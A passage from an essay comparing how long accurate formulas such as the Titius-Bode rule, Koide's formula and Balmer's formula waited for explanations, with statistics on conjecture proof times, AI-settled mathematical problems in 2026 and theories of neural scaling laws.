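| Neptune (found 1846) | 128 | 38.8 | 30.1 | +29% |
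| Pluto (found 1930) | 256 | 77.2 | 39.5 | +95% |

Few people cared about the rule at first, since, as the Linda Hall Library notes, it is not hard to find some series that fits six numbers. Then William Herschel discovered Uranus almost exactly where the rule would have put the next planet. Astronomers became interested in the empty place at 2.8 AU, and a group organised a search. Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, which orbits at 2.77 AU, by accident before they did. He noticed a faint moving object on 1 January 1801 while making a star catalogue in Palermo, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's calculations helped astronomers find it again.

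Ceres is only about 1,000 km across, and by 1807 astronomers had found three more small bodies in the same region. These fit poorly with the Titius-Bode rule, which was supposed to give the distances of planets, but Neptune was stronger evidence against it. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams both started from the rule's distance when they calculated where an unseen planet must be to disturb Uranus. Le Verrier's direction was correct to within one degree, but Neptune was almost 9 AU closer to the Sun than the rule predicted.

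Statisticians have not agreed on how impressive the rule's successes were. *Fitting random stable solar systems to Titius-Bode laws* (Hayes and Tremaine, 1997) reviews three attempts to judge them. In 1969 I. J. Good compared the rule with planets placed at random and got odds of between 300 to 1 and 700 to 1 in favour of the rule being real. He left out Mercury, Neptune and Pluto and guessed how large a penalty to apply for doing so. Bradley Efron instead assumed that the gaps between planets always grow outwards, and the odds fell to 8 to 5. Conway and Zelenka repeated Efron's analysis in 1988, leaving out only Pluto, and got about 1 to 1. The data had hardly changed, so nearly all of the difference came from assumptions about how planets might otherwise be arranged.

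Hayes and Tremaine preferred to start from physics. Planets that come too close together disturb each other's orbits, and the room a planet needs grows with its distance from the Sun. If each planet needs a zone that extends a fraction V of that distance on either side, and neighboring zones touch, then each planet is (1 + V)/(1 − V) times as far from the Sun as the one before. When V is one third, the distance doubles from each planet to the next.

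They generated thousands of random systems of nine planets, threw out those whose planets were too close together, and fitted each of the rest with a rule of the same form. The random systems fitted about as well as the Solar System. When they allowed one gap and let each system ignore its three worst-fitting planets, the Solar System's error measure was ten to thirty times smaller than the average for the random systems. They suspect this is only because astronomers had chosen those exceptions to suit the Solar System.

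The discovery of planets around other stars has revived interest in the Titius-Bode rule. *The reliability of the Titius-Bode relation and its implications for the search* (2020) compares real systems with 900 random ones and concludes that the real planets are not spaced independently of each other. *Exponential distance relation (aka Titius-Bode rule) in extra solar planetary systems* (2023) makes a similar comparison with 4,000 random systems, but accepts that random systems with more realistic spacing fit better. These results do not establish the rule, because regular spacing, which Hayes and Tremaine also expect, does not specifically support 0.4, 0.3 or exact doubling.

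### Koide's formula

The electron has two heavier relatives, the muon and the tau, which have the same charge. Physicists call the three of them charged leptons, and no theory predicts their masses. At the end of 1981 Yoshio Koide, who was working on models in which such particles have smaller parts, found that

(mₑ + m_μ + m_τ)/(√mₑ + √m_μ + √m_τ)² = 2/3

The ratio would be 1/3 if the masses were equal and close to 1 if one were far larger than the others, so 2/3 is exactly halfway. Robert Foot interpreted this value geometrically in *A note on Koide's lepton mass relation*. If the three square roots are the coordinates of an arrow, the arrow makes an angle of exactly 45° with the direction in which all three coordinates are equal.

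The electron and muon masses were already well known, so the formula predicts the tau's. *What Physics Does The Charged Lepton Mass Relation Tell Us?* (Koide, 2018) gives the prediction as 1776.97 MeV, an energy unit that physicists use for mass. The measured value in 1982 was 1784.2 ± 3.2 MeV, more than two error bars above the prediction. According to *The strange formula of Dr. Koide* (Rivero and Gsponer, 2008), Koide responded in 1983 by adding a correction term to fit the measurement. In 1992, new experiments gave about 1777 MeV, which made the correction unnecessary.

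The agreement has held since then. *Measurement of the τ-lepton mass with the Belle II experiment* (2023) reports 1777.09 MeV, with errors of 0.08 and 0.11 MeV. Saad (2026), in *A Catalog of Lepton Mass Textures from Koide and Alikhanov Relations*, uses a current value of 1776.93 ± 0.09 MeV, which makes the ratio 0.666664. The prediction is still within half an error bar of that value, even though the experimental error is now about 35 times smaller than in 1982.

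There is a serious theoretical reason to doubt that anything lies behind the accuracy of Koide's formula. In a physical theory, a particle's mass depends slightly on the energy at which one measures it. A theory that explained the formula would normally do so for the masses at some high energy, but the formula holds for the masses of particles at rest. With the masses at the energy of the Z boson, a particle about 50 times as heavy as the tau, the ratio is 0.19 percent too large, which is nearly a hundred times the uncertainty. Koide himself says that on theoretical grounds the formula should not work for the masses it fits.

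In *Family Gauge Symmetry as an Origin of Koide's Mass Formula* (2008), Sumino proposed new particles whose effects would cancel this shift exactly. Koide finds the idea attractive but lists defects in it, including unwanted particle decays that the theory makes unavoidable. He and Toshifumi Yamashita have suggested a modified version. Both versions add unobserved particles whose properties, rather like Kepler's planetary densities, were chosen to protect the formula.

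Hübner (2026), in *A minimization theorem for the Koide ratio and its Standard Model calibration*, notes that no symmetry of the standard theory of particles predicts the relation. He declines to estimate the odds that it is a coincidence, because they depend so strongly on which masses one considers possible beforehand. He instead tests a related coincidence. Adding the charm quark to the three leptons gives a ratio of 0.4000025, very close to 2/5, the lowest value any fourth mass could produce. But the match fails under other standard definitions of the charm quark's mass, and when he searched 2,640 similar combinations of particles, this one ranked only 24th.

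Rivero and Gsponer give an even simpler warning. Squaring the sum of the square roots of the six quark masses and dividing by the sum of the masses gives 1.572, within about 0.1 percent of π/2, and nobody thinks this means anything. Koide's ratio does not carry over well to the quarks. Saad finds 400 ways to build Koide's relation and a similar one for neutrinos into a scheme that fits the measurements, so even if the relation is real, we can infer little from it about its cause. After 45 years, physicists have neither explained Koide's relation nor shown it to be an accident.

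### Prout's whole numbers

Koide was right to keep his formula despite one bad measurement. William Prout's hypothesis conflicted with measurements for longer. In 1815 he suggested that the weights of all atoms are whole-number multiples of the weight of hydrogen, perhaps because they are made of hydrogen. Carbon is close to 12, nitrogen to 14 and oxygen to 16. But chlorine is about 35.5, and better measurements did not bring it closer to a whole number. In 1860 the chemist Jean Stas, who had made some of the best measurements of the century, dismissed the hypothesis as an illusion.

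It was still odd that so many elements came close to whole numbers. In 1901 Robert Strutt calculated that the chance of so many near misses was only about one in a thousand. Frederick Soddy supplied the missing idea in 1913, that atoms of one element can have different weights. He called these varieties isotopes. By 1920 Francis Aston had separated those of chlorine in a mass spectrograph, which bends a beam of charged atoms by an amount that depends on their mass. About 76 percent of chlorine atoms weigh close to 35 and the rest close to 37:

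0.758 × 34.97 + 0.242 × 36.97 = 35.45

Chemists had measured the average weight of a mixture, and no single atom had the weight that seemed to refute Prout. But his hypothesis was not quite right. Four hydrogen atoms weigh 4.031 on the scale where carbon is 12, while a helium atom weighs 4.003. The missing 0.7 percent is released as energy when the nucleus forms, in accordance with Einstein's E = mc². Nuclei also contain neutrons, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, so atoms are not made only of hydrogen. The modern explanation accounts for the whole numbers, the small departures from them, and the weight of chlorine.

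### Babylonian cycles and Ptolemy's circles

Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from cycles they found in centuries of records, as far as we know without a model of how the Moon moves through space. They found that eclipses tend to repeat after 223 lunar months, about 18 years and 11 days. In the last centuries BC they used a lunar month of 29.530594 days, within half a second of the modern value.

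Ptolemy, writing in Alexandria around 150 AD, did have a model, in which a planet moves on a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moves on a larger circle around the Earth. This accounts for why Mars sometimes appears to stop and go backwards. His tables, and others derived from them, remained in use for about 1,400 years.

Astronomers eventually dropped both systems. They never found causes for epicycles, because there are none, but the newer theories explain quite precisely why the old methods worked. An eclipse requires the Moon to be new or full and also close to one of the two points where its path crosses the Sun's. The Babylonian method worked because the Moon returns to the same crossing point every 27.21222 days, and 242 of those periods differ from 223 lunar months by less than an hour.

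Ptolemy's epicycle for Mars is really the Earth's orbit. Because the Earth moves, Mars appears from here to have the reverse of the Earth's motion added to its own. The ratio of the epicycle's radius to the main circle's should therefore equal the ratio of the Earth's orbital radius to that of Mars, which is 0.656. Ptolemy's value was 0.658. For Jupiter, both ratios are 0.192. These ratios were free constants in Ptolemy's system, one for each planet, but are relative distances from the Sun in Copernicus's system of 1543.

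The equant, which Kepler used in his first model of Mars, can also be explained. With the centre of the circle halfway between the Sun and the equant, it gives almost the same directions as Kepler's ellipse and area law. The largest difference is about e²/4 radians, where e is the eccentricity of the orbit. For Mars, with e = 0.093, that is 7.5 arcminutes, which accounts for nearly all of the eight-arcminute discrepancy Kepler found.

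Ptolemy's astronomy therefore belongs with Drude's theory and not with the Titius–Bode rule. It predicted directions well, but its users were wrong about why, and it failed on other quantities. In Ptolemy's model, the Moon is almost twice as close to the Earth at some times as at others, so it should sometimes look nearly twice as wide, but anyone can see that it does not.

### Constants and predictions

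Counting constants and new predictions would have helped with some of these cases. Balmer's formula and the Titius–Bode rule began in similar ways, with a number series that someone had fitted to a handful of measurements:

| | Balmer | Titius–Bode |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted constants | 1 | 3, plus a special value for Mercury |
| First data | 4 lines, to about 1 in 40,000 | 6 distances, to within 5% |
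| Later successes | 29 more lines by 1913 | Uranus and Ceres |
| Later failures | none in the same series | Neptune and Pluto |

The formula fits Mercury only because Mercury is given a special value of N. If N kept halving towards the Sun, Mercury would have N = ½ and a distance of 0.55 AU, which is 42 percent too far. Titius also had to leave one place empty, though Ceres was later found there.

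In 1801, however, the rule had made two predictions and both had come true. Someone who only counted successes would have trusted it. Precision was the better clue at that time. Balmer's formula matched four wavelengths to 1 part in 40,000, which amounts to about 18 digits of information, and he used five of them to set his constant. The rule matched six distances to within 5 percent, which amounts to about eight digits, and its three constants and special case use up perhaps half of those. Its correct predictions for Uranus and Ceres, to within 2 percent, add only three or four more. Researchers also kept finding new hydrogen lines that could have refuted Balmer, while new planets turned up about once in a lifetime.

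Koide's formula is hard to judge for the same reason. It has no fitted constants, and the tau's measured mass agrees with it to about 1 part in 20,000. Its precision is closer to that of Balmer's formula than to that of the Titius–Bode rule. But there are only three charged leptons, so the tau's mass is the only prediction it can make about them. Nobody knows how many other combinations of masses physicists tried and forgot.

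A single failure is not decisive. Chlorine seemed to refute Prout's hypothesis, as Neptune had refuted the Titius-Bode law. But Prout's hypothesis differed in that many elements still had atomic weights close to whole numbers, and Strutt's calculation made this hard to ignore.

None of this would have revealed what was wrong with Drude's or Sommerfeld's model. They had fitted no constants, and their formulas were accurate. The evidence against the models came from their other predictions, about the heat capacity of metals in Drude's case and the number of components in a spectral line in Sommerfeld's. To find out whether electrons in metals behave like a gas, physicists needed to measure how much heat the electrons absorb. They would have learned very little from checking the Wiedemann–Franz law in another metal.

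## How long did the gaps last, and what closed them?

The gaps ranged from 12 years, for Sommerfeld's fine-structure formula, to about 1,460 years, for Ptolemy's epicycles. The median for the thirteen closed cases in the table is 75 years, counted up to the theory that lasted. In the final column, "borrowed" means that the mathematics of that theory came from another field, and "in use" means that people in the same field already had it.

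| Regularity | Published | First accepted explanation | Final theory | Years to first | Years to final | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy's epicycles | c. 150 | 1543, Copernicus | 1609, Kepler | 1,393 | 1,459 | in use |
| Kepler's laws | 1609 | 1687, Newton | same | 78 | 78 | partly invented |
| Infinitesimals | 1684 | 1821, Cauchy | c. 1861, Weierstrass | 137 | 177 | invented |
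| Count of primes | 1798 | 1896, Hadamard and de la Vallée Poussin | same | 98 | 98 | borrowed |
| Prout's whole numbers | 1815 | 1913, Soddy | 1932, Chadwick | 98 | 117 | in use |
| Wiedemann–Franz law | 1853 | 1900, Drude | 1928, Sommerfeld | 47 | 75 | in use |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 2026, Alpöge and Claude | same | 167 | 167 | in use |
| Balmer's formula | 1885 | 1913, Bohr | 1926, Pauli and Schrödinger | 28 | 41 | borrowed |
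| Heaviside's operators | 1893 | 1916, Bromwich | c. 1950, Mikusiński | 23 | 57 | borrowed |
| Fine-structure formula | 1916 | 1916, Sommerfeld | 1928, Dirac | 0 | 12 | partly invented |
| Delta function | 1927 | 1945, Schwartz | same | 18 | 18 | invented |
| Critical exponent of 1/3 | 1945 | 1971, Wilson | same | 26 | 26 | borrowed |
| Parisi's formula | 1979 | 2006, Talagrand | same | 27 | 27 | in use |
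| Simplex method | 1947 | open | open | 79 so far | 79 so far | |
| Coarse-graining | 1971 | open | open | 55 so far | 55 so far | |
| Replica method | 1975 | open | open | 51 so far | 51 so far | |
| Koide's formula | 1981 | open | open | 45 so far | 45 so far | |

Each end date is the year the explanation appeared, because acceptance is usually too gradual to date. Some entries are debatable. The Riemann hypothesis counts as closed because a mathematical gap ends with the first accepted proof, even though nobody yet understands the proof. The simplex method counts as open because smoothed analysis has not explained why the number of steps grows only about linearly. Talagrand proved Parisi's formula but did not justify the replica method that produced it, so the formula and the method have separate entries. The table omits the Babylonian eclipse cycle, which nobody can date, and the Titius–Bode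 rule, which may be a coincidence.

### The median, with and without the open cases

The median wait was 47 years for a first accepted explanation and 75 years for the final theory. The two differ because some early explanations, such as Drude's and Bohr's, turned out to be wrong. The median is more informative than the mean, which is 181 years for the final theory but would be 74 without Ptolemy.

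Both medians ignore the four open cases. This biases them downwards, since a regularity that takes 200 years to explain can't appear among the closed cases until the 200 years are over. Counting Koide's formula as a gap of 45 years would also be wrong, because its gap will be longer than that. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They use the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts each case for as long as anyone has observed it and then drops it. For the time to the final theory, it works like this:

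1. Five of the 17 gaps closed within 41 years, so 12/17, or 71 percent, were still open.
2. Koide's formula, the replica method and coarse-graining drop out at 45, 51 and 55 years. Nine cases remain.
3. The next gaps closed at 57, 75 and 78 years. Multiplying 12/17 by 8/9, 7/8 and 6/7 leaves 47 percent.

The share of gaps still open falls below half at 78 years, so the median length rises from 75 to 78 years. The median time to the first accepted explanation rises much more, from 47 to 78 years.

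The Kaplan–Meier estimate also depends less on the table's date. In October 2026, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open, the median time to the final theory among closed cases would have been 66 years. The Kaplan–Meier median would have been 78 years, as it is now.

### Famous successes and forgotten formulas

These seventeen cases are a poor sample of all accurate formulas, because people remember a formula mainly if someone explained it. In 1596, for example, Kepler tried to fit the distances of the planets with five nested regular solids. The fit was rough and the idea led nowhere, and historians mention it mostly because his later work was better. Less famous people must have published many such formulas.

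Including a few missing failures would change the result considerably. If we add the Titius–Bode rule as a formula still unexplained after 260 years, the Kaplan–Meier median rises from 78 to 98 years. If we also add four forgotten formulas of similar age, it rises to 117.

The table is also biased in the other direction, because a formula that someone explains within a few months never becomes a famous puzzle and so is left out. Nobody knows how many such formulas are missing, so it is hard to say whether the true median is higher or lower than 78.

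Start dates also depend on hindsight. The gap for the critical exponent begins in 1945, when Guggenheim showed that several fluids shared it. But Verschaffelt's measurements had pointed to the same exponent around 1900. Starting there would lengthen the gap from 26 years to about 71 and raise the median time to a first accepted explanation from 47 years to 71. In 1900, however, the measurements looked like an annoying disagreement with van der Waals's theory, and they looked like early evidence of universality only after Wilson's work.

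### How long conjectures wait for a proof

Conjectures are easier to study statistically because there are more of them and their dates are clearer. Hisano and Sornette's *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2012) dates 144 of the conjectures on Wikipedia's list. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60 of these, and 84 were still open. The simplest model that fitted was a constant 1 percent chance of a solution each year, which gives an average wait of 100 years and a median of 69.

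A naive average of the solved cases would have given a much lower figure. The number of new conjectures on the list grew by about 2 percent a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, so most of the conjectures are fairly young. About 7.4 times as many appeared in 2012 as in 1912. A wait of 100 years is therefore 7.4 times rarer in the record than it would be if conjectures had appeared at a steady rate. With a 1 percent chance of a solution each year, the solved conjectures would have an average wait of

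1/(0.01 + 0.02) = 33 years

which is a third of the true average. The same model implies that a third of all conjectures are solved at any time. Hisano and Sornette's fit used 42 solved and 80 open conjectures, which is close to a third, though they chose the rate partly to match this ratio.

They were cautious about the result because three other distributions fitted about equally well, and they suspected that the list was missing many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove. The journal version has a more modest title, *Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (2014).

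Hisano and Sornette nevertheless made one forecast, about P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland had used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50 percent chance of an answer by 2024. Hisano and Sornette's estimate was 41 percent. This appears to be a mistake, because their rate gives 41 percent for the full 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem, to 2024. The problem was still unsolved in 2012, and at their rate the chance of an answer in the remaining 12 years was about 11 percent. 2024 passed without a proof.

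In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (2020), Bergal applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator to conjectures from Wikipedia and found a median time to resolution of 117 years. That is 70 percent longer than Hisano and Sornette's median, although both studies used Wikipedia. She lists biases that could skew the estimate in opposite directions. People may forget old unsolved conjectures, but they also remember especially hard ones.

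The first problem is extreme in lists of successes. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tabulates conjectures proved since 1960. The Adams conjecture took 8 years, the Weil conjectures 24 and the Heawood conjecture 78. Because the table omits conjectures that are still unproved, it can't be used to estimate how long a conjecture posed today will typically wait for a proof.

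A constant chance per year also implies that a conjecture that has been open for 150 years is as likely to be resolved next year as one posed last week. This can't be exactly right, since the easy conjectures are resolved first, but the data are too sparse to rule it out. They don't support the idea that a long-standing puzzle is overdue for an explanation.

### Which strategies worked?

People tried broadly the same strategies in most of these cases, and none of them worked every time:

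| Strategy | Where it worked | Where it did not suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Sharper measurement | Tycho's positions ruled out Kepler's circular orbit for Mars | Better atomic weights left chlorine at about 35.5 |
| Change of variable | Rydberg's wave numbers turned Balmer's fractions into a difference of two terms | Widom's ratios put magnetic data on one curve but left the exponents unknown |
| Exactly solvable case | Onsager's flat magnet showed that mean-field exponents can be wrong | Ising's line of spins led him to doubt that the model could ever describe a magnet |
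| Joining two regularities | Newton connected the Moon's orbit to falling bodies | Combining Koide's formula with a similar one for neutrinos allows 400 schemes |
| Studying where the formula fails | Fowler's ratio of 4.0016 made Bohr allow for the motion of the nucleus | Physicists knew for decades that fluids did not have an exponent of 1/2 |
| Importing mathematics | Complex analysis gave a proof about primes | Probability theory explained the simplex method only for random problems |

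More precise measurement helps when it measures the right quantity. Stas could have measured chlorine's atomic weight to ten digits and still have had an average over a mixture of isotopes. Aston made progress by measuring the masses of individual atoms instead.

Changing the variable is probably the easiest strategy, since anyone could have taken the reciprocal of Balmer's formula in 1885. Rewriting a formula does not explain it, but this change made Bohr's job easier because the new form is a difference of two terms, which looks like a difference of two energies.

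A failure helps most when there is already a theory to correct. Bohr could answer Fowler's objection quickly because he knew which simplification he had made. With critical exponents, the failure became useful only after Onsager's exact calculation had produced different exponents.

The most successful explanations used several of these strategies. For hydrogen, Rydberg changed the variable, Ritz combined spectral lines and Fowler found a small discrepancy. These steps made the formula easier to explain and Bohr's theory easier to test, but Bohr still had to suppose that atoms have stationary states.

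### How often was new mathematics the missing piece?

New mathematics was the main missing piece in only two of the thirteen closed cases:

- Six needed a new physical idea. These were the moving Earth for Ptolemy's epicycles, attraction towards the Sun for Kepler's laws, isotopes for Prout's numbers, quantum states for Balmer's formula, the limit of two electrons per state for the Wiedemann–Franz law, and spin for the fine-structure formula.
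- Four needed a new argument that used mostly existing mathematics: the count of primes, the Riemann hypothesis, Heaviside's operators and Parisi's formula.
- Two needed new mathematics: infinitesimals and the delta function.
- One needed a better question. For the critical exponent, Wilson asked how a magnet's couplings change with scale.

This classification takes some judgement. Newton had to add limits to ancient geometry, and the quantum mechanics of 1926 turned existing mathematics into a new formalism. Dirac worked out the algebra of his equation himself, although William Clifford had described that kind of algebra in 1878. If we include these three, new mathematics was at least part of what was missing in five of the thirteen cases. Counting Riemann's extension of the zeta function as a new formalism would make it six.

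Infinitesimals and the delta function were both methods whose users already trusted the answers. Weierstrass and Schwartz supplied definitions that made the methods legitimate, and showed where the methods fail. In the physical cases, new mathematics never closed a gap without a new physical idea.

### Does AI shorten the wait?

In 2026, AI systems settled several old mathematical problems. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, another OpenAI model constructed a non-sofic group, which is one that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In September, according to Quanta Magazine, 10,000 AI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The table below also includes two results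 from later in the year.

| Problem | Posed | Settled | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | 1946 | May 2026 | 80 |
| Non-sofic group | 1999 | August 2026 | 27 |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown | 2000 | September 2026 | 26 |
| Local smoothing | 1991 | October 2026 | 35 |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 167 |

The count for the Navier–Stokes problem starts in 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for it. Counting from Jean Leray's 1934 work on it would make the wait 92 years.

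The median gap here is 35 years, but we can learn little about AI from it, because most of the waiting took place before the models existed. The share of open problems solved in a year is a more useful measure. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the release fully solves 63 percent of the 372 and settles special cases of another 27 percent. The release includes proofs for 90 problems from an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important in mathematics.

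At Hisano and Sornette's rate of 1 percent a year, mathematicians would need about 20 years to settle 90 problems out of 500. The model used an average of about three hours of ordinary computing time on each result. OpenAI has since withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which hardly affects the comparison. The 20-year estimate is rough because the two lists of problems are different. AI has clearly shortened the wait for some proofs, although the model did not solve most of the 4,000 problems.

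AI also shortens the time between a proof and its acceptance. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. His argument grew to more than 500 pages, and according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, no computer-checked version existed until November 2026. By then such checking was quick. Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and two months later could do it in 30 hours. The startup Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, which fills tens of thousands of pages, and found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

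The local smoothing conjecture shows how short both stages can be. Christopher Sogge proposed it in 1991. Waves can focus sharply at particular moments, and the conjecture limits how sharply they can focus on average over time. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. 爱范儿's *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model produced a proof for every dimension on 18 October and a Lean version the next day. The proof uses a new auxiliary differential equation. It also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the dimension of a set that contains a unit line segment in every direction. Wang and Joshua Zahl had proved the three-dimensional case of that conjecture only the year before.

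Some of these proofs use the same strategies as the historical cases. Leech and colleagues explain that, for the October result that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, the model made two existing methods of comparison compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a trick from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. He had used it in geometry and was stunned to find it in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". *What the Machine Invented* (2026) reports a search of the October papers for new mathematical instruments, with categories that include established methods in new settings and rediscovery without citation.

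An OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances partly because it looked for a counterexample. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood suggests in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, says in the same article that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Willingness to doubt the conjecture may therefore have mattered more than any new tool.

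### Proving a conjecture and finding the concepts to state one

The five problems that AI systems settled in 2026, from unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis, had all been stated precisely beforehand. Sogge had already decided which property of waves to measure and what limit to put on it, and his conjecture was strong enough to imply several others. The auxiliary equation was an invention, but it was a means to a goal that someone else had set.

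Only three of the thirteen closed gaps involved a precise claim that lacked a proof: the prime number theorem, the Riemann hypothesis and Parisi's formula. For the other ten, nobody could yet have stated precisely what to prove. In 1885 one could ask why Balmer's formula works, but there were no axioms from which to derive it. Bohr's derivation is short given his assumptions, and Schwartz's result about the step function takes one line given the definition of a distribution.

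In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes the same experience from his own research. Once he had the preliminaries right, his second-best theorem was "shockingly easy to prove", and the preliminaries were easier still. A test that gives a model the definitions and asks for the proof would miss most of the difficulty of such work.

*Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) suggests one way to tell whether an AI system has found a new concept. A new concept is usually short and makes it possible to prove other results, while a counterexample is usually long and specific to one problem. The paper's main example is group theory, which gave a new description of the old question of which equations can be solved by a formula. Schwartz's distributions also fit, since Malgrange and Ehrenpreis soon used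 them to prove a general theorem about differential equations. Alpöge's original proof, at 17 million lines, does not look like a short concept, although it may contain one.

Nobody can apply this criterion until other people have used the new idea for a while. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which tested AI systems on unpublished problems, considers finding good conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving theorems, but says there are no concrete proposals yet for an experiment to measure this ability. The absence of famous AI-made concepts is therefore weak evidence that AI cannot make them. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, expects AI to propose conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026).

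For now, the proofs are arriving much faster than anyone can absorb them. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to study them. Henry Yuen writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that the Lean version of an AI proof in his own field "doesn't give me any understanding", and he expects understanding to take time. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do new things with the ideas in all 372 results if they understood them, though he allows that people might leave that task to AI as well.

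Understanding a single proof may also be easier than understanding a whole field. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) distinguishes the first from "making sense" of a field, which can require new concepts and a change in which questions people consider central. Wilson's work on critical points did this for physics, providing a new method as well as the exponents.

The four open cases in the first table mostly need this kind of work. OpenAI's models settled the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in November, but the usual speed of the simplex method remains unexplained because nobody has said precisely which problems count as usual. The replica method has no agreed statement of when it should work. Koide's formula may be an accident, so there may be nothing to prove. Coarse-graining comes closest to having a precise open question, since Arz has constructed a space in which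 mathematicians can look for the fixed point that Wilson's explanation requires.

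## Which regularities of neural networks are explained?

The first broad measurements of how modern neural networks improve with scale date from 2017, so none of the gaps in this section can be much longer than nine years, compared with a historical median of 78. Theorists have at least partly explained some of these regularities within about a year. They have proposed several rival explanations for the most useful one, the scaling law, but have not agreed on any of them.

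### Scaling laws

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on increasingly large subsets of each task's data. For all four tasks, the error fell as a power of the amount of data. Earlier theory mostly gave exponents of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones were usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Better network designs lowered the error without changing the exponent.

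Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, then measured language models with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. When a model had enough data and training, its loss was

L = (N_c/N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, so a model twice as large has a loss about 5 percent lower. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights. The exponent was 0.095 for the amount of data and 0.050 for computing power. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of one with 48 narrower layers.

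Both numbers in the formula are free constants. N_c depends on how the software cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has no deeper meaning. Even the exponent depends on how one fits the data. In Kaplan's formula the loss falls towards zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly, so the real loss must level off at some floor L₀. Fits that subtract a floor give an exponent of about 0.35 for the Chinchilla models, which Google DeepMind trained in 2022. Supporters of quite different theories can therefore each cite measurements that agree with them.

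### Geometry, skills and crowding

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the geometry of the data. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but the properties that matter for a task may vary in only d independent ways. Then:

1. A network with N weights can divide this d-dimensional space into about N cells, each with a width s of about N^(−1/d).
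2. Within a cell, the network approximates the true function by a linear one, which leaves an error proportional to s².
3. The loss grows as the square of the error, so it is proportional to s⁴, which is N^(−4/d).

The exponent should therefore be about 4/d. Sharma and Kaplan tested this by training "student" networks to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The formula worked well there but much worse for language models, where an exponent of 0.076 implies that d is about 53, but the dimension they measured was at least 90. This does not refute the theory, because 4/d is strictly only a lower limit on the exponent, but it means that the theory does not predict the exponent's actual value.

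*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) supposes instead that a network learns separate skills, such as adding numbers or recalling a certain fact, and learns the most common ones first. If the kth most common skill has a frequency proportional to 1/k^(α+1), the skills a network still lacks after learning n of them have a total frequency proportional to 1/n^α. If every skill takes the same number of weights, the loss falls as N^(−α).

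The same assumptions connect two exponents that had been measured separately. A rare skill appears often enough to learn only in a large dataset, so if the exponent for size is α, the exponent for data should be α/(α + 1). This relation is roughly right at best. Kaplan and his colleagues measured 0.076 for size, which predicts 0.071 for data, but they measured 0.095. The Chinchilla exponent for size, 0.35, predicts 0.26 for data, while two published fits to the same models gave 0.28 and 0.37.

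Both of these theories derive the exponent from the data. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives it mainly from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Among many directions in m dimensions, some pair must have an angle whose squared cosine is at least about 1/m. These overlaps cause errors, so the loss should fall as 1/m, largely regardless of how common each feature is. In four families of open language models, the measured exponent for m was 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1.

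The argument rests on simulations of a small model that Liu and colleagues did not solve exactly. It also covers only a network's width. To predict how the loss depends on the total number of weights, they would have needed to know the effect of depth.

### Two attempts to predict the exponents

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the exponent for data from two properties of the text:

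1. Tokens that are farther apart are less closely related. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls as n^(−β).
2. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in this correlation is about 1/√P. A network can therefore use only the previous n* tokens, where n*^(−β) = 1/√P. This gives n* = P^(1/(2β)).
3. More context makes the next token easier to guess. The remaining uncertainty falls as n^(−γ).
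4. Putting n* into step 3, the loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories written by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
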